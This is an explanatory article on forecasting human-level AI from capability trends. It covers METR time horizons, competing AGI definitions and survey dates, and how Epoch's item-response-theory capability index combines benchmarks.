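# Forecasting human-level AI from capability trends, and when the economy would feel it

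## The argument from capability trends to economic change

AI forecasting tries to estimate when machines will match people across some stated range of work, and how that would affect jobs, wages and growth. Reaching that point is usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though forecasters disagree about the range of work and therefore about the date. Some dates come from asking experts. Others come from an argument about trends, in which forecasters measure how capable AI is, find how fast the measure is rising, extend the line until it reaches human ability, and allow some time for firms to adopt the technology. Much of the argument's appeal is that each step seems checkable, but it rests on four separate premises, and people who accept one often reject another.

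### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its tasks from data, unlike older software, which follows instructions a programmer wrote. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Examples from OpenAI are GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

A model learns through a training algorithm, which compares the model's output with a reference answer and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) so that the next output comes closer. Developers repeat this over trillions of pieces of data. *Training compute* is the total number of calculations the process takes. It has grown more than fourfold a year because of bigger budgets and more efficient chips, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an explainer by the careers charity 80,000 Hours (updated October 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and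 colleagues, 2026) puts the current cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. In the most important version since 2024, developers give a model problems with checkable answers, such as mathematical puzzles, have it write out its reasoning, and adjust its weights to favour reasoning that led to correct answers. Enough of this training produces a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, an early example, scored 70% in 2024 on science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer; GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing. 80,000 Hours estimates that reinforcement learning has since grown from a tiny fraction of training compute to more than half. A forecaster who tracked only the older kind of training in 2023 would have missed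 this progress.

Developers can turn a model into an *AI agent*, which can pursue a goal with little human oversight, by giving it a web browser, a memory and software that lets it plan and act over many steps. Agents are important to economic forecasts because few jobs consist only of answering questions.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. As models improve, they saturate benchmarks, meaning that they score so near the maximum that the test can no longer separate the best models. The research group Epoch AI built the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark to stay beyond the reach of frontier models, but GPT-6 Astra saturated it in just over a year.

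A *doubling time* is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is d months, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. A doubling time of seven months gives a factor of 3.3 a year, and four months gives a factor of 8. Over three years these become factors of 35 and 512, so a forecaster who cannot choose between the two doubling times is left with estimates that differ by a factor of about 15.

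A *median forecast* is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely to have happened as not. For a panel, it is usually the median of the members' answers. The date alone doesn't show how uncertain the forecast is or what it assumes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for example, the median expert put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying 50% by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though only roughly, since the medians come from separate questions.

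### The four premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Capability can be placed on a scale, so that one number can stand for how able a model is.
2. Capability will go on rising along that scale in a known way.
3. Some level on the scale amounts to human-level AI.
4. Economic disruption, meaning a large and measurable change in employment, wages, productivity or growth, follows human-level AI, or partial progress towards it, after a delay that one can estimate.

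A forecaster has to supply a quantity for each. Premise 1 calls for today's level, C. Premise 2 calls for a growth rule, in the simplest case a constant doubling time d. Premise 3 calls for a threshold H, and premise 4 for a lag L. If growth is exponential, then

date of disruption = today + d × log₂(H / C) + L

where log₂(H / C) is the number of doublings between today's level and the threshold.

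A worked example can use the *time horizon* that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes for each model. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured in human experts' working time, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, often 50%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities again* treats that number as rough. The threshold in this example is 167 hours, or one month of work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose that length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, partly because a new employee needs about a month to start being useful. It is only a stand-in for H, because the tasks are all software and research tasks.

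Going from 12 to 167 hours is a 14-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. The trend reaches 167 hours in spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, and in spring 2027 if each takes four. If disruption lags by five years, for example, it falls in 2033 or 2032.

The same calculation shows how measurement errors affect the forecast date. If METR's measurements are ten times too high, the correction adds only 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months at the slower rate and 13 at the faster. Kwa and colleagues defend their own trend similarly. The logarithm keeps the delay small when the measurements are too high, but it doesn't help if the scale measures the wrong thing. Real work is rarely scored automatically, and it often involves other people, changing conditions and a need for high reliability. If the test tasks leave out what makes a job hard, C and H describe only the tests, and the formula predicts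 when AI will pass them rather than when it will be able to do the job.

An error in the doubling time, by contrast, is multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. In the example, a three-month difference in d moved the date by 11 months. With ten doublings to go, it would have moved the date by two and a half years. Growth also may not follow a constant rule. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, a slowdown, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible by 2030. If progress stops below H, the date never comes. If AI speeds up AI research, d shrinks as C rises, and 80,000 Hours suggests that such a feedback loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to the differences between test tasks and real ones, and much less to noise in the measurements.

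Setting the threshold H too low has the same effect on the forecast date as overestimating today's level by the same factor. Both make it too early. Raising H from a month of work to a year delays the date by 25 months at the slower rate or 14 at the faster. Differences in definition can cause much larger errors. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, compares two questions from one 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Confusing the two would give an error of 69 years, which a better trend line would not correct.

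A ten-year error in the lag, L, moves the forecast date of economic disruption by ten years, however fast capability grows, and past lags vary widely. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains trailed the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, although gaining users falls short of disrupting an economy. L could even be negative, since premise 4 allows disruption to begin with partial progress, before any model reaches H. Sarma and colleagues separate three events that forecasters tend to conflate: a capability exists, firms deploy it, and society measurably changes. They point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

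The argument also needs all four premises to hold at once. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all four together about a 41% chance. This limits how strongly the argument supports its conclusion. Human-level AI could still be more likely than 41%, because AI could get there by a path that the trend does not show.

### From computing power to measured performance

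In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's, which set a threshold but gave no way to measure progress towards it. Computing power was the first measure that forecasters could extrapolate with any confidence. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that human-level AI would follow once ordinary computers matched the capacity of the human brain, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later made a similar case for the middle of this century. In the terms above, C was the speed of existing hardware, H was an estimate of the brain's, and the growth rate came from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sarma and colleagues, who trace this history, note the later judgement that matching the brain's hardware is not enough, because algorithms, data and training methods also matter.

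Forecasters then turned to the compute used to train actual models. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, both then at OpenAI, found in 2018 that this compute had been doubling roughly every 3.4 months since 2012. Two years later Jared Kaplan and colleagues published *scaling laws*, which describe how a model's errors fall predictably as compute and data increase. These laws gave forecasters an empirical reason to treat compute as a guide to performance.

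Ajeya Cotra, at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. Cotra used biological yardsticks, such as the computation a brain performs over a lifetime, to estimate how much training compute would be enough for AI that transforms the economy, and then projected when developers would have that much. The median forecast was about 2050, which Cotra revised to about 2040 in 2022. The weak point was the biological inputs, because estimates of the brain's computing capacity vary by orders of magnitude and modest changes to the inputs could shift the answer by decades.

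Forecasts based on measured performance don't rely on comparisons with the brain. In 2023 the researcher Richard Ngo proposed describing an AI by the longest time allowance at which it still beats knowledgeable people. A "one-month AGI", for example, would outperform most experts who had a month for the task. Kwa and colleagues measured something similar. They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, ran models from 2019 onwards on the same tasks, and found that the models' time horizon, the length of task they could handle, doubled about every seven months. Extending that trend, they projected that models would reach month-long software tasks around mid-2029. Human working time is a convenient unit because it can be used for both premises 1 and 3.

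The growth rate has been harder to settle. METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 196.5 days (about six and a half months) over the whole period. 80,000 Hours puts the doubling time since 2024 at four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes uncertainty over which of two such rates to use in a forecast. The long-run trend implied a best time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. To allow for a possible speed-up, the forecaster chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below 15 hours and the same chance of one above 40. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at 12 hours, one doubling short of the median, with ten months of the year left.

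### The present spread of views

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will more likely than not arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May 2026. Assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions) in 2047. The economists whom Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expect the US economy to grow only about 3.5% a year even if AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

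## What counts as human-level AI

The threshold H has no agreed value because forecasters often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" to mean different things. Some mean AI that can do all human work, others include only work done at a computer, and a few include only the work of an AI company. They also disagree about whether AI has to match a typical worker or the best one, and about how much it may cost.

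### Every task or every job

The most cited definitions of human-level AI come from surveys of AI researchers that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the October 2023 survey. It was answered by 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading venues, about 15% of those invited.

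One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) would arrive, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate group of 774 forecast when *full automation of labour* would arrive, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

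The respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, the 69-year gap noted earlier. At the 10% level the gap was ten years, from 2027 to 2037. Consistent answers would put the two dates close together, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, or nearly.

The same thing had happened in the first wave. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in May and June 2016. The researchers expected it to take 45 years to automate all tasks and 122 to automate all occupations. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, yet expected it to take 109 years to automate the job of AI researcher. The figures were 74 and 124 years for those who had studied in North America. Different people answered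 the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the answers.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That difference could account for 69 years only if the other group thought such a disruption quite likely. The full-automation group also had to estimate first when four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and to name an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may well have led them to give later dates. The occupations they named most often were computer and mathematical jobs, which looks like a poor guess now that coding and mathematics are among the things AI does best.

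In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two other ways respondents may have misread the questions. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have forecast when AI would be adopted, despite being told not to.

The question format also affected the answers. Half the respondents gave a year for a set probability, and the other half gave a probability for a set year. The 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally to get the published date of 2047.

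This effect cannot explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because the gap appears in the raw answers even when the question format and time period are the same. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that respondents' median probability within 20 years was 30% for the milestone covering every task and 2% for the one covering every occupation. Adamczewski also finds that other writers report the task date far more often than the occupation date, and proposes merging the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. Merging stops people from picking the date they prefer, but the merged figure does not date any one event, so it cannot supply H.

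The 2023 answers are also old. Respondents gave their dates about a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. A fourth wave followed in 2024, but its results were still to come as of AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, and Sarma and colleagues were still using the 2023 wave as the latest large survey in early 2026.

Other surveys use the HLMI label for easier milestones. Grace and colleagues took their wording from an earlier survey, which required only that AI do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, and deliberately made it stricter. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires AI to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, and the median forecast is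 2030. The 2047 forecast is also for HLMI, but its definition includes physical work.

Forecasting platforms need a different kind of definition, because someone must eventually decide whether the event has happened. Metaculus settles its questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI by capability thresholds. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such thresholds had come down to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics. These thresholds are easy to check, but a system could meet all of them and still be unable to do most jobs.

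### Milestones for computer-based work

Several newer definitions leave out physical work. 80,000 Hours describes a "digital worker" that can do most of the virtual jobs people do, and expects it by the early 2030s if trends continue.

The Forecasting Research Institute gives the most exact definition. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. However, a footnote to the same results describes the threshold differently, as top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

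The institute asked the panellists whether more than half of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The 80% chance, and the medians that depend on it (2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters), therefore refer to the panel's agreement rather than to the arrival of AGI itself. The dates include any time the panel needs to recognise AGI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines its milestones by what an AI company would choose to give up.

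- *Automated Coder*: the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher* (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Only TED-AI describes human-level ability in general. For the other two, the company compares AI without people to people without AI. The company could prefer the AI alone and still get much better results from using both, so an Automated Coder would not necessarily put any engineer out of work.

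*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave separate median dates for the Automated Coder: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These medians are already out of date, because in November Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR, which is more demanding, would arrive in 2027. They also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, again assuming no deliberate slowdown.

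Comparing such forecasts requires overlooking some differences in how they define human-level AI. FutureSearch, which tracks how forecasters change their minds, treats AGI as the point when machines can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It acknowledges that this definition only loosely matches what some of the forecasters mean.

### Hard cases

AI's abilities are uneven. 80,000 Hours reports that in October 2026 AI settled hundreds of major open questions in mathematics, including many that people had failed to answer for decades. But it judges AI to be further from human level in most domains outside coding, cybersecurity and mathematics. A system could help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and still fail at visual tasks that people find easy.

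Such a system would not be HLMI, which covers every task and requires machines to work unaided. It would probably also fall short of the Forecasting Research Institute's milestone, which requires a system to beat strong professionals in every occupation, because some office jobs depend on reading images. But it might well be an Automated Coder or even a SAR, since neither milestone depends much on sight. Whether it would be TED-AI depends on how many failures "virtually all" allows.

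The 2023 survey respondents did not foresee this profile. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem of this kind, three years longer than they expected it to need for *every* task. How hard people find a task is a poor guide to when AI will manage it, so a single impressive result is weak evidence that AI is near human level at other tasks.

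The definitions also differ on cost. Suppose an AI matches top experts at all office work but costs $500 for work that a person does for $50. It would qualify as TED-AI, which has no price limit. It would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of $250 and, even for office tasks, the researcher surveys' limit of just under $50. If the cost halved every year, the system would meet the institute's limit after one year and the surveys' limit after a little over three. A forecaster who ignores cost can therefore be right about ability and still be several years early. For the Automated Coder and SAR, price matters only if it changes which option the company prefers, and a rich company in a race might accept a very high price.

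The hardest case for a forecaster is an AI that can do every task in a job but cannot hold the job. An accountant also has to notice which task needs doing, remember what a client said in March and catch mistakes before they spread. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues had experienced workers judge AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's list of occupational tasks. They project that by 2030 models will complete most text-based tasks at a "minimally sufficient" quality 88–97% of the time. In a job with 20 such tasks a week, an AI that succeeded at each 90% of the time would get through only 12% of weeks without a failure, if failures are independent. People fail at tasks too, but a competent employee usually notices and repairs the damage.

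Such an AI could satisfy the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, which counts tasks, if it beat strong professionals at them. But it would not be a digital worker, and a company could not replace its engineers or researchers with it. It would count as HLMI only if coordinating a job's tasks is not itself a task. Respondents who thought it wasn't had good reason to date full automation later than HLMI, so part of the gap in the surveys may reflect a real difference between the two, though this seems unlikely to explain all 69 years.

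### Choosing a threshold score

A trend forecast needs a number for H, such as a time horizon or a score on a *capability index*, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one figure. None of the milestones above comes with such a number, so forecasters have to choose one.

Choosing a threshold is still reasonable, because the forecast date depends on its logarithm and a moderate mistake therefore changes the date only a little, as with errors in today's level. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows how much the choice can move. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that an Automated Coder would need a time horizon of three years at 80% reliability, but cut this to one year after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months. That is small beside the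 other uncertainties. The reason for the cut is less reassuring, because a new model's performance moved the threshold (H) as well as the measured level (C). Learning from a new model is sensible, but a forecaster who lowers H whenever C rises will see the two converge faster than the trend alone implies.

There may be no finite time horizon that counts as human-level. Lifland and colleagues say it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People and their organisations complete projects that last for years, and there is no obvious project length at which a skilled team starts to fail half the time. AI that fully matched them would have an unlimited horizon, which a trend with a constant doubling time never reaches. On this view, the trend has to steepen to reach human level, and forecasters disagree strongly about how much it will. But few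 jobs require anyone to work for more than a year without being checked, so AI with a horizon of about a year could be enough to replace most workers without matching people in every respect, though only if the test tasks resemble the job.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel evidently does not treat the ability to complete day-long software tasks as the threshold for AGI. The experts' median forecast is that AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, but their median date for AGI is 2050. Superforecasters put the same milestones at 2028 and 2047.

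Index scores also have the problem that they combine all of AI's abilities, while most of the definitions depend on its weakest ones. In a plain average, a model that scores 100 on nine tests and 10 on a tenth gets 91, the same as a model that scores 91 on all ten. Only the second might be able to do every kind of work. A threshold on the average could be useful if strengths and weaknesses always rose together, but AI is better at coding and mathematics than at most other things, which suggests that they do not.

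Lifland and colleagues prefer a measure closer to the milestone, *coding uplift*, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In August Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, expected an Automated Coder when it reached 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 would then grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Raising the threshold to 32, the median in the group's full model, would add less than four months.

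Although the threshold is now easier to defend, the present level of uplift is harder to measure. METR's study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believed was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4, which is probably an overestimate. Going from 1.04 to 4 would take 31 months at Kokotajlo's rate, because uplift minus 1 would have to grow 75-fold. Lifland and colleagues got similar dates from time horizons, uplift and company revenue, which they find somewhat encouraging. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

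A finite score can reasonably represent a narrow milestone such as the Automated Coder, if the forecaster gives a range and fixes it before the next model appears. It is much less reasonable to use one to represent human-level AI in general, whose definitions depend on cost, the weakest skill and whether AI can hold a job.

### Current dates

None of the milestones in the table requires firms to have replaced anyone.

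| Milestone | Definition | Who dates it | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |
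| HLMI, cognitive tasks only | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | Forecasters surveyed by the AI Futures Project | Median 2030 |
| "Weak" and "strong" AGI | AI passes set capability thresholds, in some cases including robotics | Metaculus, as reported by Sarma and colleagues | About 2030 |
| Digital worker | AI can do most virtual jobs | 80,000 Hours | Early 2030s, if trends continue |
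| AGI, office work | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals on 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it arrives before 2100 (80% likely) |
| Automated Coder | The leading AI company would rather lose its software engineers than AI coding | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Medians November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030; since overtaken by the SAR forecast |
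| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |

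## Combining many tests into one capability scale

Tracking a long trend requires a measure that works for both weak and strong models, and no single benchmark does so for long. Epoch AI (2026) reported in January that all models together had solved 17 of the 48 private problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, its hardest set of mathematics problems. By September, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model alone scored 98%, which leaves almost no room to measure further improvement. FrontierMath also can't distinguish between early models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on it, although GPT-2 was far more capable. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which is too short for the trends that forecasters want to extend.

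A capability index combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that new tests can track progress as old ones saturate. The hard part is working out how scores on different tests compare.

### The logistic model

Schools and examination boards have the same problem when students sit different exams. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

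P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- θ is the *ability* of the person or model.
- b is the *difficulty* of the question, on the same scale as ability. When θ equals b, the chance of a correct answer is 50%.
- a is the *discrimination*, which sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If a = 1 and a model's ability rises from 0 to 1, its expected scores on three tests change as follows.

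| Test | Difficulty b | Score at θ = 0 | Score at θ = 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −3 | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| Middling | 0 | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Hard | 3 | 5% | 12% | 7 |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but the score rises about eight times as much on the medium-difficulty test as on the easy one. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) give a fairer comparison because they rise 2.7-fold on all three tests.

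Following one benchmark over time can be misleading. If ability rises steadily from 0 to 4, the score on a test of medium difficulty goes from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. Progress seems to be slowing even though it isn't. On a hard test, the same steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration.

Discrimination varies considerably between real benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty on its scale but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 points of extra ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar ability, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range of abilities.

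### Linking tests through shared models

Two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other results connect them. Suppose again that a = 1. An old model scores 73% on test X, so its ability is 1 above X's difficulty. It scores 12% on test Y, so its ability is 2 below Y's difficulty, and Y must be 3 harder than X. A new model has taken only Y and scores 73%, which puts its ability 1 above Y's difficulty and 4 above X's. The new model is therefore 3 units more able than the old one and should score about 98% on X.

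Ho and colleagues, at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Real slopes are unknown and real scores are noisy, so they fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared errors across all the scores. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They used each model's average score on a benchmark instead of its results on individual questions, which many developers don't publish.

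The data alone do not determine the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The method used no information about release dates or training compute, but it still ranked newer models above older ones in roughly the order users would expect.

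The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, applies this method to regularly updated data. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The two models are 0.84 apart on the Rosetta Stone scale, so one Rosetta Stone unit equals about 24 ECI points. This conversion gives GPT-4 a score of 125, close to the 126 that Epoch published in September 2026 using much more data.

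*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that Epoch keeps saturated tests such as WinoGrande in the index because they extend the series further back in time. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because it has too few scores for them.

### The November 2026 revision

On 4 November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The logistic curve is the same, but the new method produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best fit. Epoch now publishes the mean of those values, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the model's true position if the statistical model is right. Epoch had published intervals before, but Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, consider the new ones better justified. They also say the new method lets researchers compare two models directly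 by counting how often one comes out ahead of the other across the plausible fits. This is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap.

The revision also changes how much each score counts. A plain least-squares fit treats every score as equally reliable. The new fit estimates how noisy each benchmark is and assumes that the noise shrinks as scores approach 0% or 100%. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores outside that range provide little information about its ability.

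A benchmark measures a model's ability less precisely when the model's score is close to 100%. For a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, typical noise is 10 percentage points if a model scores 50%. One ECI point changes the expected score at that level by about 5 percentage points, so the noise leaves the model's ability uncertain by about 2 ECI points either way. At 95%, the noise falls to 4.4 percentage points, but one ECI point changes the expected score by only 1 percentage point, so the uncertainty grows to more than 4 ECI points. *A benchmark is a sensor*, which assumes that noise is the same at every score, reports a larger effect for FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% on that benchmark gives an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% gives 176 ± 4.

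On a logistic curve, only infinite ability would guarantee a score of 100%, so Epoch counts anything above 99.9% as 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that the results depend on this choice. For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the curve predicts a score of 99.9% for a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch had set the limit at 99%, the gap would be 22 points. A model's other scores dilute the effect, but the strongest models have the most near-perfect scores, and forecasters care about those models' positions.

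### What the current scores mean

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record in November 2026 with a score of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. It and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models in mid-November. In September the leaders had been GPT-6 Astra at 166, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. The September scores were calculated with the old method, so the revision could account for some of the eight-point rise since then.

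Small gaps between leading models' scores mean little because the scores are uncertain. In Epoch's data from the start of September, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were all within 1.5 points of one another, and each had a 90% interval about six points wide. Intervals tend to be wider for models that score further from the two that fix the scale. GPT-5 is one of those two, and GPT-5.1, which scores very close to it, had an interval just over two points wide.

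An ECI point has meaning only in relation to other measures. Its effect on a benchmark score depends on how steeply that benchmark's scores rise with ECI. Near a score of 50%, one point adds about 5 percentage points on ARC-AGI and 2 on WeirdML. Epoch AI reports that, when it launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. The Rosetta Stone data give nearly the same figure. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizon grew in proportion to e^(3.69θ), so it doubles with every 0.19 units on their scale, or about 4.5 ECI points.

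Ratios of ECI scores are meaningless because Epoch chose the zero point for convenience. Fable 5.2 scores 174 and GPT-5 scores 150, but that doesn't make Fable 5.2 16% more capable. Forecasts also use a different formula than they do for time horizons, because the ECI rises by addition instead of doubling. The wait in years is (H − C) / g, where H is the threshold, C is the current score and g is the number of points gained each year. At the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for reasoning models, a threshold 28 points away would take two years to reach.

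The ECI offers no help in choosing H, however, because nothing on its scale marks the ability of a person.

The claim that equal intervals on the scale represent equal gains in capability rests on a convention. Epoch says that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But if every ability θ were replaced with e^θ and the benchmark curves were adjusted to match, the new scale would predict exactly the same scores and rank the models in the same order, while linear growth on the old scale would become exponential growth on the new one. The best defence of Epoch's scale is simplicity, since it uses one shape of curve for every benchmark, while the exponential scale would need differently shaped curves for easy and hard ones. That is a reasonable ground for preferring Epoch's scale, but it does not show that capability itself grows linearly.

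### Is capability one quantity?

The index assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues say that this assumption is false and that they made it to see how well the simplest method would work.

Epoch's subject scores show that a model can lead another on the general index but trail it in a particular subject. Epoch calculates a Math-ECI and a SWE-ECI (for software engineering) from the relevant benchmarks and puts both on the general index's scale. A Math-ECI of 170 means that a model does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 170. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra for software, at 167, despite being behind it on the general index.

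Models from the same developer can depart from their general capability scores in consistent ways. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that Claude models in most generations had done better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores predicted, though the mathematics gap had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Ho and colleagues saw a related pattern in their prediction errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat its predicted score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, while several Claude models fell short on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. Greg Burnham of Epoch analyzed nearly the same data and found that two independent dimensions explained most of the variation. The first was close to general capability, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

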